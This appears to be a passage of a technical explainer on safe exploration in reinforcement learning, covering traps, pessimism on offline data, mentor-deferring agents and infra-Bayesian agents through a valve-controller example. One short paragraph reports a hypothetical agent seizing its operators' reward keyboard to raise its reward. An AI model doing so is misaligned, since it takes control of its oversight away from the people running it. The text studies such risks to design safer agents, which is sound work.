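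Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret in ergodic environments fall into traps when traps exist. Strong asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement, since it does not count what the agent has already lost, but the theorem shows that even this requirement is dangerous.

Cohen and colleagues also ran simulations on a grid of 100 cells, where each cell had a 20 percent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. They tested Inq, Thompson sampling and BayesExp, an agent that explores whenever it expects to learn enough. All three explored until they fell into traps, even though their initial beliefs gave every cell a 25 percent chance of being a trap.

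### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem describes what happens in the limit but doesn't specify when. The definition puts no condition on any finite number of steps, so a controller that engineers will retire after ten years could wait until year eleven to try C and still meet it. Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no computable agent is asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, so no real program meets the definition exactly.

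The proof also depends on very strange worlds, such as the one where the fourth try of C leads to paradise. A reader commenting on Cohen's online post about the theorem, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, objected that the guarantee covers universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow. The reader argued that people know this won't happen, so they can get the best results without exploring so exhaustively. Cohen replied that people are only "pretty sure", and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

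As the reader rightly objects, the proof fails if the designers can exclude the strange worlds in advance. Cohen is right that the problem remains even then, since doubt about whether a valve tolerates a setting is ordinary engineering uncertainty. But this reply shows only that safety requires giving something up, which is a weaker conclusion than the theorem's claim that agents with this particular goal are doomed.

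One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out forever. An asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump to find out whether it could fly.

Another reader asked what weaker guarantee would still be useful without simply telling the agent to maximize its expected reward. Cohen had no good answer, apart from the paper's result about an agent that defers to a mentor.

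### An agent that can decide to stop exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment it might be in, and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. It follows the policy with the highest expected reward over all the environments, including the value of anything it might learn. Unlike an optimistic agent or a Thompson sampler, it takes account of both how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be.

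If the valve controller gives C a 90 percent chance of being good and its designers score a wreck at −1,000, it stays at A rather than try C untested. It would use the low-pressure seal test that an optimistic planner skips, because earning 0.2 for one step and then choosing the better setting is worth 0.2 + 0.99 × (0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 60), or about 86, compared with 60 for staying at A without testing. If no such test exists, the controller never leaves A, even if C is good.

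Cohen and colleagues give an example of how such an agent can stop exploring. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, if that step ever comes. Under the agent's prior, action 1 has a 25 percent chance of giving 1 from the first step and a 50 percent chance of always giving 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1.

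Always taking action 0 is worth 0.5. If the agent tries action 1 once at the start, it has a 25 percent chance of earning 1 forever. Otherwise, it loses one step's reward and returns to action 0, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value of trying action 1 is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, so the agent should explore.

Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every world in which the action starts to yield a reward by then, and the chance that it never does rises to 102/103. Another try is worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1, or about 0.455. That is below 0.5, so the agent never tries again. By the same arithmetic, a single failure at step 8 or later permanently ends its exploration. If action 1 starts to yield a reward at step 200, the agent will continue to get half the reward it could.

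This agent is not asymptotically optimal, and Cohen and colleagues consider its behavior reasonable given their theorem. Giving up asymptotic optimality can be sensible even when nothing is dangerous. Leike and colleagues describe a choice where the first option is known to be almost perfect, one of the others is perfect, and the rest give no reward. Suppose there are 1,000 other options, the first option gives a reward of 0.995, the perfect one gives 1, and the discount factor is 0.99. A Bayes-optimal agent always takes the first option, and over 1,000 steps it gets 5 less reward than it would from the perfect one. A Thompson sampler tries about 500 of the others before it finds the perfect one, and loses about 500.

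### Dependence on the prior

The caution of a Bayes-optimal agent depends entirely on its prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which is Bayes-optimal under a prior that gives some probability to every computable environment. They showed that for any computable policy, some prior of this kind makes AIXI follow that policy unless the expected future reward from doing so becomes very low.

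This construction, called the dogmatic prior, gives a high probability to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy but gives a reward of 0 forever once it deviates. Suppose the chosen policy keeps the valve at a poor setting, B, which earns 0.02 per step and is worth 2. If the prior puts 99 percent of its weight on this world, any other setting has an expected value of at most about 1. The controller therefore stays at B and never tries A, which is worth 60. Experience cannot correct the belief, because this world and the normal one produce the same observations as long as the controller stays at B.

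The chosen policy could also be to open the valve to C immediately. A Bayes-optimal controller would wreck the plant at the first step if its prior predicted punishment for doing anything else. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any policy and any finite lifetime, some prior makes that policy the only optimal one. Bayes-optimality alone therefore guarantees neither that an agent will learn nor that it will be safe.

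The usual remedy for a prior that discourages learning is to add exploration, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling. But this brings back the problem that the agent eventually tries C, however unlikely it thinks C is to be good.

A reader of Cohen's post asked why the paper did not recommend Bayes-optimality. Cohen answered that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but that nobody can say the balance is right, because "it all depends on its prior". He preferred that people guide the agent toward situations where it can learn at less risk, as parents do. The paper compares this to making a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck.

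## Penalising untested actions when learning from fixed data

An agent that people guide toward safer situations still has to act while it learns. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded experience, such as hospital records or logs of human driving, and acts only after training ends. For the valve controller, the records might be several years of operators' logs. If the logs include an earlier wreck at setting C, the controller can learn what C does without causing another one.

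Optimism has no benefit while an agent learns from fixed data, because the agent cannot try an overvalued action and correct the estimate before deployment. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as policies that "confidently choose poorly supported actions and fail on deployment". The usual remedy is to subtract from each value the uncertainty term that an optimistic method would add. However, this also makes the agent avoid good actions that appear rarely in the data.

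### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built the penalty into the training of the value estimates. Ordinary Q-learning reduces the squared difference between each estimate and its target. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) minimizes

α × (average Q of the learned policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ × (average squared error on the recorded data)

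Both averages in the first term are over the states in the records. Training lowers the values of actions that the learned policy favors and raises the values of actions that appear in the data, and α sets how strongly. If the learned policy acts exactly as the operators did, the two averages cancel and only the ordinary error remains. In the version that Kumar and colleagues used most, the first average becomes log Σ exp Q(s, a), a smooth approximation to the highest estimate in each state. They needed only about 20 extra lines of code.

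Suppose the operators kept the valve at A on 98 percent of steps and used two other settings, F and G, on 1 percent each. If the controller stores a separate value for each setting, a full round of training leaves each estimate below its target by

α × (learned policy's share / operators' share − 1)

Suppose α is 1 and the learned policy currently chooses A and F equally often. The estimate for F ends up 49 below its target, because the policy chooses F fifty times as often as the operators did. The estimate for A ends up about 0.5 above its target.

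Setting C never appears in the records, so the squared error does not include it. If the learned policy gives C any probability, the first term can lower C's estimate without limit. In a neural network, the estimate can fall only so far, because it shares parameters with the estimates for settings in the data.

### What the lower bounds cover

Kumar and colleagues proved that if training only pushes values down, without the upward push on recorded actions, then with high probability every estimate is at or below the true value, provided that α is large enough. With the upward push, the guarantee applies only to the average value of the actions the learned policy takes, so individual estimates can still be too high. In the example, the policy ignores G, so the estimate for G ends up 1 above its target. Kumar and colleagues accept this because the version with the upward push underestimates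 the policy's value much less.

α must be large enough to outweigh the sampling error in the targets. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so a smaller α is enough for a larger dataset. Another theorem covers training in which the policy changes along with the estimates, provided the policy changes slowly.

These theorems assume that the records contain every action the learned policy might take. Their formulas divide by the operators' share, which is zero for C, so they give no guarantee about C's estimate, even though CQL pushes it down harder than any other. The theorems also cover only tables, linear functions and some idealized neural networks. Kumar and colleagues left deep networks to future work.

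In practice, CQL's estimates did come out low. On one set of data for the simulated robot Hopper, CQL valued its own policy at 43 below what the policy earned. Many robot controllers instead correct their estimates by taking the lowest of two ordinary ones. This works when the agent can try its actions, but it was far too weak on the fixed Hopper data, where it gave a value 3.7 million too high. Taking the lowest of 20 estimates still gave a value about 24,000 too high.

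CQL's policies also performed well. The table gives some of their scores, on a scale where 0 matches random behavior and 100 matches an expert.

| Task and data | CQL | Best other offline method | Copying the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random and expert data | 110.5 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| Two-legged walker, random and expert data | 91.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Running robot, data from one mediocre policy | 44.4 | 45.5 | 36.1 |
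| Four-legged robot in a medium maze | 61.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, human data | 37.5 | 8.1 | 34.4 |

CQL's advantage was largest where the data mixed good and bad behavior. An agent that copies such data copies the bad behavior too, while CQL can favor the recorded actions that worked. Where the data came from a single policy, CQL roughly matched earlier methods. Trained on 1 percent of an earlier agent's experience, CQL scored 14,012 in the Atari game Q*bert, against 384 for the best alternative. With 10 percent, it fell behind in Asterix and Seaquest.

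### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, studied a more direct form of the penalty. Their method, pessimistic value iteration, works backward from the last step of a task and scores each action as

estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γ(s, a)

With high probability, Γ bounds the estimation error for all states and actions at once. It can be the same term that an optimistic method adds as a bonus. If the penalised score falls below zero, the method sets it to zero, since the rewards lie between 0 and 1.

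In the valve example, the optimist compared the upper Hoeffding bounds for A and C and opened the valve. A pessimist compares the lower bounds, 45 for A and 0 for C, and stays at A.

The penalty also guards against lucky results. Suppose the operators tried a setting E four times and averaged 0.9. An agent that trusts averages would value E at 90 and switch to it. A pessimistic agent subtracts 0.76 per step because E has so few trials, and scores it at 14. If E kept averaging 0.9, it would need 12 trials to overtake A. Jin and colleagues use the term "spurious correlation" for the danger of favouring an action because of lucky results, which is a form of maximization bias.

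Their main theorem limits the loss compared with the best policy to twice the sum of Γ along that policy's path. For a single choice, the chosen action is worth at least its pessimistic score, which is at least as high as the best action's score because the agent chose the highest. The best action's score is at most 2Γ below its true value. The limit on the loss therefore depends only on how well the records cover the best action, and gaps in the data about bad actions do not raise it.

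The theorem assumes that the records come from the environment in which the agent will act, but they need not cover every action. If A is the best setting, the controller loses at most about 30. If C is the best setting, Γ for C is as wide as the whole scale, so the theorem does not limit the loss. The controller would then stay at A forever and miss the 30 it could have gained from C. For environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues proved that no method can do much better in the worst case.

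When data are scarce, raising negative scores to zero can give a tested action the same score as an untested one. If the operators had tried A only six times, with the same average of 0.6, the penalty would exceed the average. A would then score 0, the same as C, which nobody has tried. Designers of a dangerous system would need a lower floor or a rule that breaks ties in favor of tested actions.

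### Whether pessimism is the best rule

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, disputed the claim that pessimism is optimal. In their setting, an agent has records of several options and must pick one for good. It scores option i as

x̄ᵢ + a/√nᵢ

where x̄ᵢ is the average reward over nᵢ trials. A positive *a* makes the rule optimistic, a negative *a* makes it pessimistic, and zero makes it neutral. They proved that every rule of this kind, with *a* no larger in size than the confidence interval allows, is minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor. In other words, its worst-case loss is close to the lowest that any rule can achieve. Optimism, which brings an offline agent no information, is by this standard as good as pessimism.

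The result has limited relevance to dangerous actions. It assumes that the records contain at least one trial of every option, so it does not apply to C. The limit on the loss also depends on how many trials the least-tested option has. With two options and average rewards between 0 and 1, the formula allows the largest possible loss until the less-tested option has about 210 trials, so before that point it guarantees nothing for any of the three rules.

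The worst case also includes worlds in which the familiar option is terrible and the unfamiliar one excellent. A pessimist does as badly in those worlds as an optimist does in the reverse. But if the plant has run well at A for years, its designers can rule out those worlds. With a wreck scored at −1,000, the controller could then lose 1,060 by opening the valve to C, but at most 30 by staying at A.

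Xiao and colleagues still distinguish between the three rules. Suppose some options are good, others are bad, and the operators tested only some of them thoroughly. The pessimist picks a good option if at least one good option was well tested, while the optimist does so if the bad options were well tested. So if the operators tested at least one good option and no bad ones, the pessimist picks a good one and the optimist picks a bad one that they neglected. If they tested only the bad options, the results are reversed.

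The pessimist's condition holds more often. If the operators had tested a random five out of ten options, the upper bound on loss would be lower for the pessimist in at least 99.6 percent of cases. With two options, the figure drops to half. Simulations showed the same trend in actual losses. Operators do not choose at random, and if they mostly avoid settings they expect to be bad, pessimism should do even better.

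Xiao and colleagues proved that no rule can be near the best possible in every problem, because any rule that does well in one does arbitrarily worse than a competitor in another. They therefore proposed a weighted criterion, which divides the loss in each problem by how hard it would be to estimate the best option's value if you already knew which option was best. Under this criterion, pessimism is nearly optimal, while the optimistic and neutral rules can do arbitrarily worse.

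The weighting makes explicit what a pessimist cares about. Failing to find the best option counts for less when the logs contain little data about it than when they contain a lot. A controller that misses a good C does not score badly, because nobody could have estimated C's value from the logs. The criterion still does not treat catastrophes differently from other bad outcomes, so it supports caution about C only indirectly.

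### The Bayesian case against a penalty

In the doctoral thesis *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, Aouali (2026) argues that an offline agent with a good prior should not be pessimistic. Aouali measures a policy by its average loss over all the environments in the prior and all the records they might produce. Under this measure, the agent does best by updating its prior on the records it has and choosing the action with the highest average reward under the updated prior. A penalty for uncertainty either leaves that choice unchanged or replaces it with an action that has a lower average reward.

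This greedy rule is not optimistic either. Like a Bayes-optimal agent, it weights bad outcomes by their probability, so it avoids C if a wreck is likely or harmful enough. If the reward includes the harm and the probabilities are right, further pessimism would only make the controller too cautious.

The proof depends on the prior being correct. Suppose a wreck counts as −1,000, and the designers give C a 98 percent chance of being good when 90 percent would be accurate. The controller values C at 68 and opens the valve. With the accurate prior, it would value C at −19 and reject it. Aouali's experiments suggested that the thesis's method tolerates some errors in the prior, but formal guarantees for a wrong prior remain an open question. When an action has no record and could be disastrous, a penalty gives crude protection against such errors.

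Unlike a simple penalty, a prior can also transfer evidence between actions. Aouali's method assumes that related actions share hidden factors, so data on some of them reduce the uncertainty about untested ones. This would help the controller judge a valve setting between two tested ones, but it could mislead the controller about a boiler whose performance keeps improving until it bursts.

### Close to the data is not the same as safe

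Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL achieves "safe policy improvement", which means that, with high probability, the new policy earns at least as much reward as the policy that produced the data, minus a margin that shrinks as the data grow. This is a narrow sense of "safe", because a controller that wrecked the plant once every ten years would meet the standard if the operators had done the same.

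CQL's penalty depends only on how the learned policy's choices compare with the recorded ones. Suppose settings F and G, which the operators used on 1 percent of steps each, both averaged 0.65, slightly better than A. F is harmless, while G has a small chance of wrecking the plant, though this has not happened yet. Another theorem by Kumar and colleagues shows that CQL in effect subtracts a penalty from the policy's total reward. In this example, the penalty for always using F is 9,900α. With α = 0.001, F scores 55 and loses to A's 60. With α = 0.0001, F scores 64 and beats A, but so does G. F and G get the same score whatever the value of α, so no value allows F while ruling out G.

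Like CQL, pessimistic value iteration cannot distinguish F from G, because its penalty depends on how many times each action was tried, and both were tried equally often. CQL's penalty depends instead on each action's share of the data. If the logs covered a million steps, F would have 10,000 trials, and pessimistic value iteration's penalty for uncertainty would be only 0.015 per step. At a fixed α, CQL would still penalize F for making up only 1 percent of the data.

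If the operators were reckless, staying close to their behavior is dangerous. Suppose they used G 500 times and A 100 times, and G wrecks the plant once in 1,000 uses on average. The logs have a 61 percent chance of containing no wrecks. If they contain none, G has both the higher average and the smaller penalty, so a pessimistic controller prefers it.

Telling the controller that unrecorded wrecks are possible does not help. With 99 percent confidence, 500 uses without a wreck rule out a wreck rate above 0.9 percent for G, while 100 uses rule out only a rate above 4.5 percent for A. A controller that assumes the worst rate consistent with the logs would therefore rate A as more dangerous, because the operators habitually used G and were lucky enough to avoid a wreck.

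The usual action can also become dangerous when the situation changes. Suppose pressure is building in the plant, and the only remedy is a relief setting that nobody has ever used. A pessimistic controller penalises the relief setting and stays at A until the plant fails. This resembles Xiao and colleagues' example in which every well-tested option is bad and the pessimist chooses one of them anyway.

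CQL offers even less guidance if the plant drifts into a state missing from the logs, because it pushes down the values of unfamiliar actions only in recorded states. Kumar and colleagues note that a learned policy may meet unfamiliar states once in use. The network's estimates in those states are guesses, and training has done nothing directly to keep the guesses for dangerous actions low. One way to address this is to penalize whole models of the world instead of single actions.

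### When learning resumes

Offline policies are often mediocre, so engineers may continue training them with new trials, a stage called fine-tuning. During this stage, the penalty on untested actions keeps the agent from collecting better data. A valve controller that still penalises every action except A will collect more data only on A.

Removing the penalty can also go wrong, because the agent may lose what it learned offline. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) traces this loss to the mismatch between the old data and the new. It proposes a short warm-up in which the agent collects some experience with its offline policy before updating anything. This recalibrates the value estimates, and the agent can then discard the old data and still learn faster than with existing methods. For the valve, the warm-up would be as safe as the offline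 policy, but the exploration after it might not be.

Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, found that the best approach depends on whether the offline policy performs better or worse than the behavior in the data. If the policy is better, fine-tuning should stay close to it, for instance by keeping the conservative penalty. If the behavior in the data is better, the agent should keep training on the data. This rule predicted the better approach in 45 of 63 combinations of task, data and training method, and favored the worse approach in only 3. When the policy and the data were about equally good, it was correct in only 2 of 8 cases.

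Li and colleagues also measure how far performance falls at its lowest point during fine-tuning. They treat a deep fall as acceptable if performance later rises high enough. Resetting an agent's network to random weights, for example, can help it learn new behavior but ruins its performance at first. In a plant that cannot be restarted, the agent may never get the chance to recover from such a fall.

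More recent work preserves some optimism during offline training for later use. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a pool of policies, ranging from one that maximizes predicted reward to one that minimizes uncertainty. In a first experiment, the most pessimistic policy did best when the task stayed the same, and the most optimistic did best after the experimenters changed the physics and the rewards. The full method, HiP3, chooses among several of these policies at every step. After fine-tuning on changed tasks, it scored 77 on average.

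Three earlier methods that also started from offline training scored between 40 and 45 on the changed tasks, while an agent that started from scratch scored 59. That agent trained partly on a learned model of its surroundings and the other three did not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pessimism, though it shows that offline training does not guarantee an advantage.

HiP3 chooses its policies by an upper confidence bound, so it is again optimistic about the unknown, this time in choosing policies rather than actions. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise uses upper confidence bounds on future performance to decide which offline policy to fine-tune. If one candidate policy would open the valve to C, its lack of trials would count in its favor. HiP3 also begins by trying out its policies on the new task to decide which to keep. Ranking them from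 the recorded data instead lowered the average score on four tasks only from 82 to 78, a small loss if a trial could be fatal. Either way, performance still dropped at the start of fine-tuning.

Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, look for a middle course. Their agent explores the edge of what the data cover, where it can learn something new but should still be able to turn back. It earns extra reward for moving toward a moderate level of uncertainty chosen by the designers, whether it starts above or below that level. A second reward, for moving along the edge, encourages it to keep exploring, because with the first reward alone it could stop once it reached the edge.

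All of this training happens in a simulator, and the policy stays fixed once the agent is in use. Engineers can test the agent's behavior beforehand and use the data it collects for the next round of offline training. In a simulated navigation task, the agent circled an uncertain region, rarely made an unsafe move, and then continued to its goal. An agent rewarded only for being at the edge stayed near one spot.

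The test favored the method, because Roknilamouki and colleagues wrote the uncertainty map by hand. Their analysis also assumes an ergodic environment, which excludes the irrecoverable states that the method is supposed to avoid. A moderately uncertain action can also be very dangerous. They advise setting the target level below the point at which the simulator's errors could lead to an irrecoverable failure. To follow this advice for the valve, the designers would have to know roughly how far it can open before the plant is at risk. The operators' logs do not show this if nobody has ever opened it that far.

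## Worst-case choice and asking for help

An experienced operator may know how far the valve can safely open even if the logs do not show it. A controller already running the plant can use that knowledge by keeping to settings it trusts and, when unsure, letting the operator choose. Researchers use the term "mentor" for such a person, or for any other trusted policy that the agent can ask to choose an action. Some designs combine a mentor with worst-case choice, in which the agent picks the plan that would do best if the world were as bad as the evidence allows.

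### The worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a Bayesian agent that chooses actions by their worst case. Its prior covers many world-models, which are complete descriptions of how the environment responds to actions. To choose an action, the agent selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. For each possible policy, it finds the selected model in which that policy has the lowest expected reward. It then follows the policy for which this lowest expected reward is highest.

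Suppose the valve controller assigns a probability of 90 percent to a model in which C is good and 10 percent to one in which C wrecks the plant. If β is 0.95, the first model's probability is too low for the controller to rely on it alone, so it keeps both. C's lowest value is then 0 and A's is 60, so the controller stays at A. If β is 0.85, the controller keeps only the first model and opens the valve.

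β therefore works as a cutoff. The agent always keeps a model with a probability above 1 − β, but it may drop a less probable one however terrible the outcome in that model. If the controller were 96 percent sure of C and β were 0.95, it would open the valve even with a wreck scored at −10,000. An agent that averaged over both models would refuse.

Worst-case choice also discourages an agent from learning, even when learning is safe. Running the low-pressure seal test first is worth 0.2 + 0.99 × 90 = 89.3 if C is good and 0.2 + 0.99 × 60 = 59.6 if it is not. The pessimistic controller uses the lower value, which is just below the 60 for staying at A, so it skips a test that a Bayes-optimal controller would run.

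Cohen and Hutter added a mentor because pessimism discourages exploration. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behavior at random, according to its current beliefs, and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world. It lets the mentor choose the action if that amount exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is 0.

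The highest possible value on their scale is 1, so A is worth 0.6 and a good C is worth 0.9. Suppose the controller thinks the operator is equally likely to use C or stay at A, and draws the margin uniformly between 0 and 2. Asking looks worthwhile only if the controller also draws a good C and an operator who uses it, which happens 45 percent of the time. The advantage of 0.3 then exceeds the margin 15 percent of the time, so the controller asks on about 7 percent of steps. If the operator opens the valve and the plant runs well, the controller rules out the bad model and starts using C by itself. If the operator keeps choosing A, the controller gradually stops asking.

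Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's value eventually reaches at least the mentor's and that its probability of asking for help falls toward zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2. Whatever β is, the agent ends up taking the better action more than half the time.

### Respecting precedent

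The main safety result covers any event that has never happened and that a program can recognize within certain limits on time and memory. By setting β close enough to 1, the designers can make it as likely as they want that the event either never happens or is first caused by the mentor, not the agent. The designers do not have to describe the event, so the result also applies to failures that nobody has thought of.

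The proof uses an imaginary world that behaves exactly like the real one until the event happens, then gives a reward of 0 forever. Both worlds produce the same observations before the event, so no evidence up to that point can make the imaginary world less probable relative to the real one. As long as the agent keeps the imaginary world among its models, an action that causes the event has a worst-case value of 0. The agent prefers any plan with a positive worst-case value, and if there is none, it asks the mentor.

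This reverses the argument that curiosity destroys an asymptotically optimal agent. That agent has to keep trying C because it can imagine a world in which the next try leads to paradise, while this one avoids C because it can imagine a world in which the first try leads to ruin. Both worlds are far-fetched, but neither agent can rule them out without trying C.

β may need to be extremely close to 1. The chance that the agent breaks a precedent is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the probability it initially gives to the twin. If w is one in a million, a 99 percent guarantee requires a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting the mentor control the actions for a while, so that wrong models lose probability to the real world and its twins.

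The theorem assumes that the agent's models of the world include both the real world and the twin. The mentor's true policy must also be among the agent's models of the mentor, and every reward the agent actually receives must exceed some positive minimum. The environment need not be ergodic or have finitely many states. But for such a broad set of models, there may be no practical way to compute the agent's beliefs. Cohen and Hutter say their agent is tractable only when the models are very simple, and they present it as a guide for designing approximations.

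Cohen and Hutter also discuss an agent whose operators type in its reward at a keyboard. A Bayesian agent might try taking over the keyboard to find out whether that raises its reward. A pessimistic agent would also consider a model in which reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and in that model the attempt would earn low reward. They offer this only as an informal motivation for pessimism.

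### Asking without pessimism

An agent can defer to a mentor without being pessimistic. Cohen and colleagues proposed Mentee, an agent that does this, as a safer alternative to asymptotically optimal agents. Mentee estimates how much its beliefs would change if the mentor acted for the next few steps, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to ask. Otherwise, it follows the policy with the highest expected reward. Mentee starts with a finite amount to learn, so its probability of asking falls toward zero, and its expected reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's.

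Mentee was tested on the same kind of 100-cell grid in which the three exploring agents had fallen into traps. Its mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked for help on 6.7 percent of steps. Over 20 simulations, it earned more reward on average than the mentor or any of the exploring agents.

Cohen and colleagues say that only Mentee's exploration is safe. When it acts on its own beliefs, it may generalize badly and destroy itself. If Mentee ran the valve, gave C a 90 percent chance of being good and scored a wreck at 0, it would value C at 81 and open the valve at the first step where it did not ask for help. Cohen and Hutter's agent, with β at 0.95, would leave the first use of C to the operator.

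### When none of the models is right

The guarantees for both agents assume that one of their models is exactly right. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) objects that the physical world is computationally far more complex than any agent in it, and that realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions. An untested action may take the agent into a region where its models fail.

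Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making for agents in this position. It distinguishes ordinary uncertainty, to which an agent can reasonably assign probabilities, from Knightian uncertainty, where it has no basis for them. The agent averages over the first kind and assumes the worst about the second. Because it assigns no probability to a danger under Knightian uncertainty, it doesn't dismiss that danger as improbable, which Cohen and Hutter's agent can do.

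In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working version of an infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on a "trap bandit". In each run, the agent chooses repeatedly between two slot-machine arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent does not know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, every pull of the better arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000.

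All the agents start by treating each arm as equally likely to be better. The Bayesian agents also assign a probability to the world being risky, but the worst-case agent does not. Some Bayesian agents are greedy, always choosing the arm with the highest expected reward, and others use Thompson sampling.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
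|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | none | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Worst-case | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

A wrong prior is the main cause of failure in this experiment. The greedy agent has no exploration bonus, yet with the wrong prior it suffered a catastrophe in 65 percent of runs. Switching to Thompson sampling made almost no difference, while correcting the prior cut the rate to 4 percent. None of the agents used confidence bounds or novelty bonuses, so the experiment provides little evidence about the dangers of optimism.

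The prior also had to be very wrong. The regrets in the table fit runs of 100 pulls, with a 1 percent chance of disaster each time the agent pulls the trapped arm. With those figures, a greedy Bayesian that knows which arm pays more often will avoid the trapped arm if it puts the probability of a risky world above 4 percent. Designers with no idea of the risk could have set the prior to 50 percent and expected the agent to be about as cautious as the worst-case agent.

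Each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to the regret on average, so the worst-case agent pulled it once in the median run. Unlike setting A in the valve plant, neither arm was known to be safe, so the agent had to try them to find out which one was trapped.

In the mostly safe worlds, the worst-case agent used the inferior arm almost every time and lost about 40 per run as a result. The greedy Bayesian had a 1.5 percent chance of losing 1,000, an average loss of 15, so the worst-case agent did worse overall. It would do better if the disaster were ten times as large, but a Bayesian with the right prior would then avoid the trapped arm too.

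### Acting alone only in familiar states

Cohen and colleagues list several older rules for when an agent should ask for help. One is to ask when the agent's highest and lowest action values are close together. This fails when the agent overestimates an untested action. If the controller values C at 90 and A at 60, the gap is wide, so it opens the valve without asking. Another rule is to ask when the current state resembles none that the agent knows, which an agent can recognize even without reliable models of the world.

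Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) base their theory in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* on similarity. In their model, the payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these chances. The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from the choices of a mentor it can ask for help. Its total extra risk compared with the mentor must shrink toward zero as the planned number of steps grows. A low average risk is not enough, because small risks add up over many steps.

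They first proved that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid it with certainty. But if the policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless, an agent that can ask for help can also learn it when mistakes are fatal.

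Plaut and colleagues' 2025 work on irreversible dynamics extended this to agents that also have to earn reward. Their agent trains a predictor of the mentor's choices. Before following a prediction, it compares the current state with earlier unfamiliar states in which it asked for help and the mentor chose the predicted action. If the nearest one is within a distance ε, the agent acts alone. Otherwise, it asks, copies the mentor's action and stores the result. It also asks at random in some familiar states, to keep training the predictor.

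Suppose the plant's states differ only in temperature, and ε is 2 degrees. If the operator chose A at 300 degrees, the controller can use A on its own at 301, but at 310 it has to ask. It cannot open the valve to C on its own until the operator has done so at a similar temperature.

The guarantee assumes local generalization, which means that if the agent copies what the mentor did in another state, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between the two states. A wrong prediction that passes the check therefore adds at most Lε to the risk. If the predictor makes R mistakes, they add at most LεR in total.

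A smaller ε makes the agent safer but makes it ask for help more often. For T steps and states described by n numbers, Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). They proved that the extra risk and the share of steps spent asking both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), apart from constants and logarithms. The average reward lost per step shrinks at the same rate.

This guarantee is stronger than asymptotic optimality because it compares the agent and the mentor from the same starting state, with each following its own path. If the agent falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided, the comparison includes everything the agent loses afterwards.

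With many features, though, the bounds shrink very slowly. The table applies the formulas without their constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing a state | ε for a million steps | Share of those steps spent asking | Steps needed before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 0.1 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 0.28 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

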